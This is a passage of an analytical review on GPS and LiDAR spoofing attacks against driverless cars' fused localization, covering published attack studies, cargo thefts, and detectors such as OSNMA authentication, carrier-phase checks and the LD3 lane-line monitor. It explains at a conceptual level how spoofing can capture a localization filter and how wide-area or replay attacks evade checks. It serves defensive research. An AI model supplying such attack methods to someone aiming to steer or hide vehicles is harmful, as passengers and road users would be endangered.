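A navigation app only gives advice, so a driver ignores the app when a crude false position makes it announce a left turn in the middle of a highway. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) designed a subtler attack, in which the false directions always matched the real streets. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Stealthily Manipulate Road Navigation Systems*, only two of the 40 people who drove in a simulator under this attack noticed it.

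The drivers did not notice that their route was wrong, which is a poor result for human supervision. But they still steered by what they could see, so the attack could send them to the wrong place, or even the wrong way onto a highway, but could not push them gradually across a lane line.

Drones and ships can be easier targets than driverless cars because they may have no source of position other than GPS. Zeng and colleagues cite a drone diverted in New Mexico in 2012 and a yacht diverted on its way from Monaco in 2013. Researchers had also defeated a road navigation system that combined GPS with inertial sensors, but Shen and colleagues count this as a single-source system too. An inertial sensor doesn't provide an independent position to check the GPS against. A yacht in open water can also go far off course before it hits anything, so its crew has time to find the error.

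In cargo theft, the false position deceives someone outside the vehicle. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) reprints part of an Ars Technica story about thieves who have taken more than $100 million of data-centre freight in the United States since June 2026. In one of the largest thefts, they spoofed the load's tracking coordinates. They may have transmitted false satellite signals or altered the tracker's data. Either way, the driver still controlled where the truck went, and only the people monitoring it remotely saw the wrong position.

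These thefts show that criminals interfere with positioning when it is profitable. Mexico's government estimated in 2020 that GPS interference devices had helped in 85% of cargo thefts there. RNTF, which campaigns for backups to GPS, cites the American thefts as evidence of over-reliance on satellite signals. The thefts do not show that the thieves could steer a driverless truck, which would require much more precise false positions.

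Jamming takes less skill than any of these attacks, and its effect is easier to recognise. For a car with fused localization, it is much like losing GPS in a tunnel, which designers already plan for.

### Attacks on what the car sees

Security research on driverless cars has mostly focused on attacks on perception, such as stickers that make software misread traffic signs. Shen and colleagues noted this in 2020, and *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) still describes research on localization attacks as scarce.

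*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) explains that lasers aimed at a LiDAR scanner can add a false wall or erase the points that represent a pedestrian. Erasing a pedestrian could kill someone within seconds, so attacks on object detection can be more immediately dangerous than attacks on positioning. But a camera or radar may still detect the pedestrian, and a false wall usually makes the car brake. A wrong position can take the car off the road even when the car detects every object correctly.

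### False LiDAR returns aimed at localization

An attacker can also use false laser returns to mislead the LiDAR locator. Nagata and colleagues tested this outdoors on a moving ground robot with three localization programs. Removing real points from the scans caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and adding false ones caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. All of these errors are much larger than the spare room a car has in its lane.

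The test used real lasers, so in that respect it was more realistic than the GPS studies, which used false positions inserted into software. However, the researchers assumed the robot relied on LiDAR alone and limited the scanner's range to 50 metres. They name fusion with an IMU as a possible defence.

Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *WIP*, tested that defence in simulation with Autoware, which matches scans to a stored map using the normal distributions transform (NDT). NDT divides the map into boxes and summarises the points in each box as a normal distribution, a cloud that is densest in the middle. It starts from the previous position estimate, then shifts and rotates the new scan to best fit these clouds. If false returns pull one match slightly off, the next match starts from the wrong place, so the error can build up and can remain after the false returns stop.

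The simulated car stood at a traffic light in four different scenes. The table gives the largest error, averaged over five runs.

| Scene | LiDAR matching alone | With IMU and speed data |
|---|---|---|
| City centre with tall buildings | 9.0 m | 7.0 m |
| Streets with lower buildings | 23.9 m | 7.1 m |
| Rural road with a cottage | 13.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Rural road with two poles | 8.7 m | 8.7 m |

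The car was standing still and its speed data was accurate, yet its estimated position moved by at least seven metres. Autoware's safety check, which rejects a position when the scan fits the map too poorly, was running throughout. Fusion cut the error by more than two-thirds in one scene but made almost no difference in another.

In Autoware's design, GPS supplied only an initial position, so the fusion had no second source of absolute position to compare with LiDAR. In the GPS experiments on Apollo, the filter had an accurate LiDAR position and rejected it. The Autoware result therefore does not show that LiDAR spoofing defeats the same redundancy as GPS spoofing.

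The direction of the error also differed. Tanaka and colleagues found that the errors remaining after fusion were mainly forward and backward, and these matter most at stop lines and turns. In one full driving simulation, with traffic on the left, an error of 4.9 metres made the car turn right too early and enter the opposite lane. In another, an error of 6.4 metres put the car on the sidewalk during a left turn, where it detected guardrails and plants as obstacles and stopped.

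Tanaka's study is a work in progress, and all of its tests were simulations. In simulations by Nagata's team, adding false points did more damage than removing real ones, but outdoors it did less, because their equipment could fill in only part of each scan. Tanaka's attack depends on adding false points, so a real attacker might cause smaller errors than the simulation suggests.

### The case for studying this threat separately

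GPS spoofing of fused localization is a separate problem mainly because it defeats a safeguard meant to stop it. The diverted drone and yacht had no backup. Apollo had an accurate backup in LiDAR, but false GPS signals alone could still make the filter reject it. A safety engineer who counts GPS and LiDAR as two independent protections would therefore overestimate the system's safety. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the problem, because it arises from the way the filter combines them.

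The other reasons concern how the error affects a driverless car:

- A metre is enough to take a car off a narrow road.
- The car can report high confidence while it is wrong, so it may have no reason to stop.
- No driver is there to object. Most drivers in the navigation-app study followed a false route, but a driver who is watching the road would be much more likely to notice the kerb approaching.
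- A fleet uses the same software. Human drivers make different mistakes, whereas Shen and colleagues expect companies to mass-produce cars with the same sensors and driving system. A weakness in one car is then probably present in the others.

None of these four features is unique to GPS spoofing. Attacks on object detection also exploit the absence of a driver, and any software fault can affect a whole fleet, though shared software also lets one update repair every car. GPS spoofing is different because it combines these features with the failure of the redundancy that was supposed to contain it. That justifies testing for spoofing specifically, but doesn't make it the greatest danger to driverless cars.

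### Would anyone bother?

Someone who wants to crash a car has simpler ways to do it than spoofing its GPS. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a $10 million server rack that disappeared on its way to Texas after someone rammed the escort vehicle and manipulated its GPS tracker. The thieves used a false position to hide the truck, but they stopped its escort with an ordinary collision.

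An attacker who has to follow the car closely could instead ram it or block its path. Ramming works on any model and requires no knowledge of the car's sensor-fusion filter. This is a good reason not to expect many such spoofing attacks.

Spoofing might appeal more to someone who wants the car to appear at fault. Shen and colleagues consider business rivalry a likely motive, because a car that drifts out of its lane looks unsafe even if it doesn't crash, and this could damage the operator's reputation. They also say they can't rule out terrorism or targeted murder, but they offer no cases of any of these. The rivalry theory also seems weak because a company caught endangering the public would lose far more than it could gain.

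Driverless cars, like civil aircraft, could also encounter spoofing aimed at someone else. But a stray signal would probably place the car far enough from its true position to fail the outlier test, so accidental spoofing is more likely to deprive a car of useful GPS than to steer it.

Testing for this weakness is worthwhile even if attacks are unlikely, because the weakness affects how much an engineer can rely on the localization system. Fixing it may also help with accidental faults. If attacks are unlikely, though, a company with limited time has good reason to put common causes of crashes first.

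### Could something else stop the car?

A wrong position does not always lead to a crash. In Tanaka's left-turn simulation, obstacle detection stopped the car on the sidewalk before it hit anything. The car had reached only about 7 kilometres an hour, so it needed little room to stop. During the right turn, nothing stopped it from entering the opposite lane. In the earlier FusionRipper simulations, Apollo had all its modules running and still hit a barrier or a stop sign.

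Obstacle detection therefore helps most when the car is moving slowly and there is something solid beside the road.

Cameras that recognise lane markings are a more direct safeguard. Shen and colleagues reported in 2020 that the latest version of Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras, and that Autoware didn't use it at all. Autoware has since added a method that compares road markings in camera images with the HD map, and Tanaka and colleagues expect it to be less affected by false LiDAR returns. The objection is therefore stronger now than in 2020, at least for cars that use such a check.

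### Could one attack reach many cars?

In the attack that Shen and colleagues studied, one vehicle follows one target, so the direct harm is limited to the people in the target car and anyone it hits. An attacker could repeat the attack on other cars of the same model, but each attempt would take time and risk discovery, and the operator might suspend the fleet after the first unexplained crash.

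Wide-area spoofing could in principle remove this limit. An ordinary spoofer with one transmitter makes every receiver in range compute the same position. Two cars driving ten metres apart would appear at a single point, and anyone who compared their positions could easily spot the error. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several synchronised transmitters that imitate the arrangement of the satellites. Every receiver in the area then computes a shifted position, but the distances between receivers stay nearly correct, and the attacker doesn't need to track any receiver.

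In tests with two real receivers about ten metres apart, a kilometre from the attack's reference point, the false positions preserved the distance between the receivers to within 0.97 metres on average. In simulation, a group of four receivers could move within one square kilometre without detecting the attack. The attack also defeats some checks that compare GPS with inertial sensors, because the false position moves when the vehicle does.

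Tibaldo and colleagues suggest that such an attack could divert entire fleets of vehicles and drones. That is plausible for vehicles that follow GPS directly, but much less so for cars that also use LiDAR and a detailed map. A single receiver's average position error was as much as 10.5 metres, compared with the roughly 6 centimetres assumed in FusionRipper's tests. A working outlier test would normally reject a sudden ten-metre jump.

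A common shift also affects each car differently. Suppose it moves every GPS position by a distance *d* in the compass direction φ. For a car heading in direction θ, the sideways part of the shift is

d sin(φ − θ)

counted as positive to the right. A one-metre shift to the east is one metre to the right for a northbound car and one metre to the left for a southbound car. For an eastbound car, it is entirely forward. If every filter followed the shift, the northbound and southbound cars would both move west. Where traffic drives on the right, that would take the northbound car towards oncoming traffic and the southbound one towards its own kerb. The eastbound car would stay in its lane and stop too early.

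A false GPS signal would not take over every car's localization filter, because the conditions for take-over change from one stretch of road to the next. A signal that took over one car's filter could fail the outlier test in the car behind. An attack that doesn't track individual cars can't adapt to these differences.

Tibaldo and colleagues connected their prototype to the receivers by cable, because transmitting the signals would have been illegal and could have caused harm. Even over cable, accuracy depended heavily on the transmitters' clocks. In one comparison, the average error was about 2 metres with good synchronisation and 49 metres without it. A vehicle's calculated position would also jump when it entered or left the affected area.

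They add that a second trusted source of position, if accurate enough, would expose even a perfect version of the attack. Driverless cars with a LiDAR locator have such a source, but comparing the two positions helps only if the software does it independently of the estimate the attacker has captured.

### How much harm could it do?

On present evidence, the realistic worst case is a crash involving one vehicle and whatever it hits. Like other severe road crashes, it could kill several people, especially at highway speed or if the vehicle is a heavy truck. Most deviations would probably end with less damage, for example with the car hitting a kerb or stopping in the wrong place.

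A fleet-wide stoppage is easier to imagine than many simultaneous crashes. If every car in an area detected that its GPS was unreliable and stopped, or if the operator suspended service as a precaution, the attack would disrupt the service without capturing any car's sensor-fusion filter. Operators can already restrict a whole fleet at once. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving in November, although this followed a state ban and is not evidence of spoofing.

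Waymo provides about 51,000 rides a day in California, an average of about 2,100 an hour, so if service stopped statewide, thousands of passengers would be affected within a few hours. An attack covering one square kilometre would directly affect far fewer, since San Francisco alone covers about 120 square kilometres, but the operator might suspend cars well beyond the attacked area.

Stopping can itself cause harm. Stationary cars could block ambulances, and Shen and colleagues warn that a car without a reliable position may be unable to find the road shoulder and may stop in a highway lane. Other drivers could then hit it. Such collisions would depend on where the cars stopped and how other drivers reacted, which the attacker would not control.

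To make many cars crash at once, false GPS signals would have to capture each car's localization filter, push the car in a dangerous direction and get past its other safeguards. Nobody has demonstrated this, even in simulation. It is reasonable to ask whether it could happen, because cars that run the same software can share a weakness, but one signal would not necessarily be able to exploit that weakness in every car at the same moment.

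## Can false GPS be detected before it reaches the filter?

Engineers can look for false GPS at the receiver, by examining the radio signals, or just before the filter, by comparing the GPS position with the car's own motion. If the alarm comes before false GPS corrupts the fused position estimate, the software can drop GPS and continue on LiDAR and the IMU, as Baidu's system does in a tunnel. There is little time to do this, because successful attacks on recorded drives took less than 30 seconds on average in tests by Shen and colleagues.

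### Signal power

Satellite signals are weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise, so the total power at the antenna should hardly change from one second to the next. False signals add power, which receivers can measure using a circuit they already contain. This circuit, called automatic gain control, adjusts the incoming signal to suit the converter that digitises it. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the circuit rapidly reduces its gain when interference arrives.

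The check works best against a strong transmitter nearby. Argo and colleagues describe how a badly set-up GPS simulator accidentally sent out signals at a 2017 navigation conference in Portland. Phones within about ten metres locked on to them and showed the wrong date or time.

Signal power is a less reliable sign of spoofing in cities, where buildings block and reflect signals and other transmitters add noise, so the readings fluctuate even without an attack. Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022) report in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* that signal-quality checks tend to perform poorly on moving vehicles in cities. Engineers can loosen the threshold to avoid constant false alarms, but the check then misses more attacks. An increase in power also doesn't distinguish spoofing from jamming, though dropping GPS is a sensible response to both.

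### Direction of arrival

Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its signals from one place. A receiver with two antennas can detect the difference, because a wave usually reaches one antenna slightly before the other. Measured in wavelengths, the difference in phase is

Δ = d cos θ / λ

where d is the distance between the antennas, λ the wavelength and θ the angle between the signal's direction and the line joining the antennas. With antennas 9.5 centimetres apart and a wavelength of 19 centimetres, a signal from directly overhead gives a difference of zero, and one arriving at 60 degrees to the line gives a quarter of a wavelength. If all the supposed satellites give the same difference, they probably share one transmitter.

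Clements and colleagues consider direction-finding effective, but say that carmakers avoid the extra antennas because of their cost and air resistance. That objection is weaker for a robotaxi, which already carries expensive sensors on its roof. Reflected signals are a more serious problem because they arrive from the wrong direction. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, warn that direction-finding may be ineffective between tall buildings. Direction-finding also gives weaker evidence when false signals come from several places at once.

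### Cryptographic authentication

Europe's Galileo satellites now let receivers check that their data is genuine, through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite sends a short code computed from its data and a secret key. The system publishes the key later, and the receiver uses it to check the code. An attacker would need the key before its release to produce a valid code for false data.

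The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* reports that public testing began in November 2021 and initial service on 24 July 2025. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, describes OSNMA as the first global authentication on an open satellite navigation signal. The Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reported that manufacturers worldwide were building it into commercial receivers.

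OSNMA is free, and ESA says that many receivers need only a software update to use it. But *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* states that the vast majority of deployed autonomous vehicles have older hardware that cannot process the new protocols. Whether a fleet can use OSNMA therefore depends on its cars' receivers.

OSNMA also protects only part of the position calculation. The receiver calculates each satellite's position from the authenticated data, but it calculates its distance to the satellite from the signal's arrival time, which OSNMA doesn't authenticate. If someone records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them, the data still passes the check even though the signals arrive late. When every signal has the same extra delay, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and computes the position of the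 antenna that recorded them.

OSNMA may also be too slow to raise an alarm before a car leaves its lane. It authenticates data about every 30 seconds, and the average successful attack in Shen and colleagues' experiments took less time than that. It still makes invented signals much harder to use.

Two newer systems also authenticate the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. Galileo's Signal Authentication Service encrypts a ranging code, and receivers can check the signal without storing secret keys. It also authenticates every 30 seconds. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* says internal testing began in December 2025 and encryption should cover the whole constellation in 2026.

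The proposed American system, Chimera, places secret markers in the GPS ranging code and later provides receivers with the markers' locations. The US Air Force Research Laboratory plans to test it on an experimental satellite (AFRL, *Navigation Technology Satellite*). Scott (2025), in *Four Pillars of Modernization*, reports that the satellite launched on 12 August 2025 and that Chimera's fast version takes six seconds to authenticate, which would be quick enough to interrupt many of the attacks in the published experiments. But Chimera is still experimental, and Cole and Shah (2026), in *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package*, write that GPS "may provide" it.

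An encrypted ranging code prevents attackers from generating the signal in advance, but they can still replay it by rebroadcasting it live. The rebroadcast contains the genuine code, slightly delayed, so the receiver needs other evidence to detect it, such as an unexpected jump in its clock error.

### Carrier phase and bumps in the road

A moving car supplies some of that evidence, because it never travels perfectly smoothly. A bump lifts the antenna by a few centimetres, and the IMU measures the movement. The bump also changes the distance to each satellite, which a receiver can track to within millimetres using the phase of the radio wave. If the antenna rises by *h*, the distance to a satellite at elevation angle E changes by

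h sin E

A three-centimetre bump brings the antenna three centimetres closer to a satellite directly overhead and 1.5 centimetres closer to one 30 degrees above the horizon. A distant transmitter would have to reproduce the right change in distance for every satellite as the bump occurred, which Clements and colleagues consider practically impossible.

Their detector predicts the phase measurements from the IMU and finds the whole-wavelength counts that best fit the satellite data. It then calculates the squared mismatch that remains, ε, scaled by the expected errors, and adds up the last ten values, which cover two seconds:

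Ψ = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε₁₀

A high Ψ triggers the alarm. The threshold is hard to set, partly because the phase repeats with every wavelength, so a mismatch of 20 centimetres looks like one of 1 centimetre. Reflections also produce high Ψ values when there is no attack. Clements and colleagues therefore measured Ψ on genuine drives in Austin, Texas, and set one threshold for moderately built-up streets and a higher one for the dense city centre.

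The simulated attacks replaced the satellite measurements with ones recorded at a slightly different moment in the same drive. These false measurements were consistent with one another and contained realistic bumps, but at the wrong times. The detector caught all three test attacks within a second using an industrial-grade IMU and within two seconds using a cheap one. The subtlest attack would have taken ten seconds to move the position by half a metre. An earlier detector, which compared positions instead of phases, took 15 seconds to catch a much more obvious attack.

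These are the most encouraging detection times in this field, but the evidence for a low false-alarm rate is weak. The researchers set each threshold at the highest value in their genuine data, so that data could not produce any false alarms. The results also depended on using the lower threshold, because with the higher one, set for the dense city centre and the cheap IMU, the detector would have caught only the most obvious of the three attacks.

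Apollo would also need changes to use this method, because its filter takes in a finished GPS position, whereas the detector needs the separate phase measurements and a close link between receiver and IMU. Clements and colleagues wrote that no commercial passenger car had such a system in 2022, though they expected future automated vehicles to adopt it.

### Why slow drift is hard to detect

A simpler detector uses only the finished GPS positions. It compares the movement between successive positions with the movement that the car's own sensors measure:

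r = Δp(GPS) − Δp(car)

If GPS places the car ten metres further along the road while the wheels are still, the mismatch between the GPS position and the wheel motion reveals the false position at once. A slow drift changes each measurement of this mismatch by less than its ordinary random error, so the detector has to add up many small differences.

Suppose the random error in each comparison has a standard deviation of σ and the drift adds *m*. After *n* comparisons, the drift has added *nm*, while the random errors, if independent, have a combined standard deviation of σ√n. The ratio between them is

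(m/σ)√n

If *m* is a fifth of σ, the drift is hard to see in any single comparison. After 25 comparisons, the accumulated drift equals the standard deviation of the accumulated random error, and after 225 it is three times as large. At ten comparisons a second, 225 comparisons take 22.5 seconds.

Waiting longer helps only if the errors are random. The half-degree heading error from the earlier example doesn't average out. It looks like a steady sideways drift that reaches 1.3 metres after ten seconds at 15 metres per second. A detector that relies on speed and heading can therefore confuse its own heading error with a dangerous GPS drift.

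### Adaptive clustering

*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) adapts a clustering algorithm that groups nearby data points and treats isolated ones as noise. A small neural network first predicts the car's movement from its speed and direction. The detector then compares this prediction with GPS and flags any difference more than five standard deviations from the running average. Only readings classed as normal update the average and the standard deviation.

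The data came from an ordinary car driven in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the researchers simulated spoofing by altering the recorded GPS positions. They tested false turns, false movement while the car was stationary, a false standstill while it was moving, and a gradual shift. Accuracy ranged from 98.4% to 99.96%.

However, the gradual shift totalled about 141 metres, while a car on a narrow local road touches the lane line after drifting 0.295 metres. The test shows that the detector can catch a false route, but gives little evidence that it can help keep a car in its lane. The figures for this attack also contain an error. The reported overall accuracy is 98.38%, but it must lie between the detector's 100% accuracy on spoofed readings and its 99.18% accuracy on normal ones.

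### Liquid neural networks

Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, of Beijing University of Technology, published two detectors in 2026 that look for drift over time. Both use liquid neural networks, which keep an internal state and adjust how quickly it changes. In simplified form, the network updates its state *h* by

h(new) = (1 − λ)h + λu, with λ = 1 − e^(−δ/τ)

where *u* is the state that the latest reading suggests, δ the time step and τ an adjustable time constant. If τ equals δ, the state moves 63% of the way towards *u* in one step. If τ is ten times as long, it moves less than 10%, so older evidence has more influence.

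The windowed detector, which Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe, examines ten readings at a time. It tracks the mismatch between GPS and vehicle motion, how fast the mismatch is changing, and whether that change is speeding up. The accumulating detector, from Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, instead carries evidence forward through the whole drive. It keeps a running total

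aₜ = max(0, ρaₜ₋₁ + qₜ)

where qₜ is the amount by which the latest mismatch exceeds its normal level and ρ controls how much earlier evidence remains. The accumulating detector confirms an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row.

Both detectors used data from an autonomous test vehicle, released by Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues in *GPS-IDS* (2024). The recordings include practical spoofing, so they are more realistic than drives with edited coordinates. The researchers trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on two others without retraining.

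| | Windowed detector | Accumulating detector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal readings flagged, main dataset | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Normal readings flagged, second location | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Normal readings flagged, continuous drive | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| Spoofed readings missed, main dataset | 4.3% | 15.2% |
| Spoofed readings missed, second location | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Spoofed readings missed, continuous drive | 2.7% | 17.0% |

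The two papers divided the main dataset differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. But both detectors produced far more false alarms on some unfamiliar data. At the second location, where trees partly blocked the sky, the windowed detector flagged 14 times as many normal readings as on the main dataset. A simpler type of neural network flagged 9% of the normal readings there, so the more elaborate design didn't help reduce these false alarms.

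The accumulating detector provides the clearest evidence that memory helps a detector catch slow drift. When Sabir and colleagues removed the running total, the share of spoofed readings the detector caught on the main dataset fell from 85% to 12%, and it missed half of the attacks. The complete version still failed to confirm one of the four attacks at the second location. On the continuous drive, it took 35 seconds on average to confirm the two attacks and raised two false alarms. A detector based on a conventional Kalman filter took 25.5 seconds and raised none.

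Two attacks are too few to show which detector is faster, and either delay could be too long for a car drifting out of its lane. At the second location, the normal and spoofed readings come from separate recording sessions, so differences between the sessions may have made the attacks easier to detect.

### Wi-Fi and mobile networks

A detector can also compare GPS with a position from Wi-Fi or mobile networks, which doesn't drift as an IMU does. Liu and Papadimitratos combine these network positions with motion sensors. They fit a smooth path to recent positions, require it to match the measured speed and acceleration, and estimate its uncertainty. An unusual gap between this path and the GPS position triggers an alarm.

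They tested the detector on six position traces from Shen and colleagues' Apollo study, including the simulated attacks, and added simulated network positions. The version using only network positions caught between 81% and 96% of the false GPS positions, at settings that wrongly flagged 5% to 15% of the genuine ones. They also drove phones around a Norwegian village during Jammertest 2024, an event with real spoofing transmissions, where the same version caught only 36% to 54% of the false positions, largely because network positions were sparse and inaccurate.

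Of these tests, this one comes closest to a fused Level 4 system because it uses the Apollo traces. However, Liu and Papadimitratos counted a GPS position as false only if it was more than 10 metres off, and a car drifting sideways would have left its lane long before the error grew that large. The tests also showed the danger of using a filter to check its own input. A detector based on a Kalman filter, which they included for comparison, did badly on the Apollo traces because false GPS had influenced the estimate it checked GPS against.

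### Comparing GPS with the camera's view

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can check whether the motion implied by GPS matches what the car's camera shows. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* describes two such models trained on driving clips from Tokyo. Each model receives up to 12 camera frames covering four seconds and a sentence describing the changes in speed, acceleration and rate of turn. It then classifies the car as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopped. If GPS implies a different motion, the software raises an alarm.

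The researchers tested the models on real drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. The models identified 23% to 32% of manoeuvres correctly before training and about 95% afterwards. Without the camera frames, the trained models still identified 82% to 86% correctly, so the motion sensors provided much of the information.

To test spoofing detection, the researchers altered the recorded GPS coordinates. Both models detected all ten false turns and all 20 cases in which GPS showed a stationary car as moving. When GPS showed a moving car as stationary, one model detected 56 of 60 cases and the other detected 53. A wheel-speed sensor could detect this last kind of attack without a camera. All 90 cases involved spoofing, so the tests don't provide a false-alarm rate.

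This method does not cover slow drift, because a car half a metre off centre is still going straight. The researchers suggest combining it with lane detection, which checks the car's position on the road directly. Their models ran on a server-grade graphics processor, needed 14 to 16 gigabytes of its memory and took about half a second per check. To save time, the software runs the model only when the motion sensors pick up a possible new manoeuvre, or on 14% of the four-second clips. Each check still needs the same hardware.

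None of these studies ran its detector inside a working fused Level 4 system.

| Detector | What it compares with GPS | Driving data | Spoofing | Fused Level 4 system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and colleagues | IMU, using carrier phase | Real, Austin | Synthetic | No |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Speed and direction | Real, Bay Area | Synthetic | No |
| Sabir and colleagues (both detectors) | Vehicle motion | Real test vehicle | Practical spoofing | No |
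| Liu and Papadimitratos, car test | Networks and motion sensors | Apollo traces | Synthetic | Recorded data only |
| Liu and Papadimitratos, phone test | Networks and motion sensors | Real, Norway | Real transmissions | No |
| *Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection* | Camera and motion sensors | Real, Tuscaloosa | Synthetic | No |

### How many false alarms can a fleet tolerate?

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of normal readings will still flag 36 of them an hour if it checks GPS once a second. Requiring several suspicious readings in a row reduces the number of alarms but delays the response to a real attack.

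Suppose a much better detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, covers 10,000 hours daily. It has ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. Now suppose that one car in the fleet suffers a real attack each year and that the detector catches 99% of attacks. The probability that any given alarm is real is

0.99 / (3,650 + 0.99) ≈ 0.00027

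or about one in 3,700. Catching every attack would barely change this figure, because false alarms make up almost the whole total. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3.7 million hours.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how often such attacks will occur. But they show why the response to an alarm matters as much as the detector. If every alarm stopped the car, the fleet would make ten unnecessary stops a day, some in traffic. If the software only ignored GPS for a short time, most false alarms would do little harm, as long as LiDAR was working well. An operator could also compare alarms across the fleet. If many cars raise alarms at the same tunnel exit over several weeks, the cause is more likely to be poor reception than a series of attacks.

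A company would need about 3,000 hours of representative driving without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its detector raises no more than one per 1,000 hours. Mohammadi and colleagues trained their movement predictor and set their detector's initial threshold using 120,000 readings, or 20 minutes of driving at the dataset's rate of 100 readings a second.

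## Can the car notice that its fused position is wrong and stop safely?

A car can also check its position after fusion, just before the planner and controller use it. The best-tested check of this kind, LD3, compares the fused position with the painted lane lines and stops the car if the two don't match. A UC Irvine team including Shen describes it in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*.

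Cameras that follow lane lines already keep many Level 2 cars centred. They measure the car's sideways position in its lane, which this kind of spoofing changes. They can't locate a Level 4 car on its map, though, because one stretch of lane looks much like the next.

### Comparing the map with the lane lines

LD3 measures the car's distance from the lane centre in two ways, counting distances to the left as positive. For the first, the software looks up the fused position on the HD map. For the second, it takes the distance to a lane line from the camera and calculates

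D = w/2 − d(left) or D = d(right) − w/2

where w is the lane width from the map. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a left line 1.45 metres from the middle of the car puts the car 0.3 metres left of centre. The software uses the nearer line, because where a lane splits, the camera may miss one line or pick up a more distant one by mistake. If the camera finds neither, LD3 keeps the last value.

The difference between the two distances, r, is the sideways error in the fused position, apart from small errors in the camera and the map. In the earlier half-metre example, the fused position put the car at the lane centre once the controller had responded, but the camera would have measured it 0.5 metres from the centre.

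One large difference could be a camera mistake, so LD3 keeps a running sum:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b)

The constant b is an allowance for ordinary disagreement. The sum grows when the disagreement exceeds b and shrinks when the disagreement falls below b, but it never drops below zero. An alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold. The example below uses a b of 0.3 metres and a threshold of 1.0.

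| Reading | Disagreement | Disagreement minus b | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 m | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 m | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 m | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 m | +0.5 | 1.1 (alarm) |

At 20 camera readings a second, the alarm comes a fifth of a second after the first reading. A single mistaken reading of 0.9 metres would raise the sum only to 0.6, and three normal readings of 0.1 metres would bring it back to zero. But a steady disagreement of 0.25 metres would never cause an alarm.

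The real detector was less sensitive than the illustration. The researchers found that the two measurements could differ by up to 0.6 metres in normal driving, so they set the allowance at 0.6 and the threshold at 0.1. With those settings, the detector does not flag a half-metre error, which is enough to put a car over the line on a narrow local road.

The researchers chose to check the fused position instead of the GPS position because fusion is normally accurate to within centimetres, while GPS is much noisier. This also avoids needless stops when the filter resists the false GPS, because the fused position is still correct.

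The check would be less useful if the LiDAR locator relied on lane lines, because both might fail together. To test whether it did, the researchers erased the lane lines from recorded laser scans in one test and moved them sideways by half a lane in another. The position error of Apollo's locator stayed at about 6 centimetres in every case. Autoware's locator doesn't use the brightness of the road surface, so its positions didn't change.

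### Stopping without a trusted position

An alarm alone doesn't protect the car, because the controller is still steering by the wrong position. Pulling onto the shoulder requires an accurate position. LD3 therefore stops the car in its own lane, which limits how long the false position can affect the steering.

After the alarm, the car plans a path along the lane centre and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A car braking at a rate *a* from speed *v* stops in time v/a and distance v²/(2a). In the tests on recorded highway drives, the average speed at the alarm was 27.3 metres per second (98 kilometres an hour), so the car needed almost seven seconds and 93 metres to stop, and it had to steer correctly throughout.

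The simplest solution would be to steer by the camera alone, but an attacker can also mislead lane detection, for example with a patterned patch on the road. LD3 therefore doesn't assume that either source is right. During the stop, a small Kalman filter combines the two sideways positions, and LD3 increases the uncertainty of whichever source shows the larger departure from the lane centre. In simplified form, the uncertainties are

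R(fused) = √(A/B) and R(camera) = √(B/A)

where A and B are the total sideways offsets that the fused position and the camera have shown over a recent period. The full version also mixes in the uncertainty that each source states for itself.

If A is 4 metres and B is 1 metre, the fused position has an uncertainty of 2 and the camera has an uncertainty of 0.5, so the camera gets four times the weight. If the fused position puts the car 0.8 metres to the right and the camera puts it 0.1 metres to the left, the weighted average is 8 centimetres to the right. A plain average would be 35 centimetres to the right, and the controller would steer much too far left.

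This rule may fail if the car has already followed the false position. In the half-metre example, the fused position shows no offset and the camera shows a large one, so the formula would penalise the camera. LD3 worked well in tests where the false position moved away quickly, before the car could follow it. A manufacturer would also need to test it with errors that grow slowly.

### Results on recorded drives

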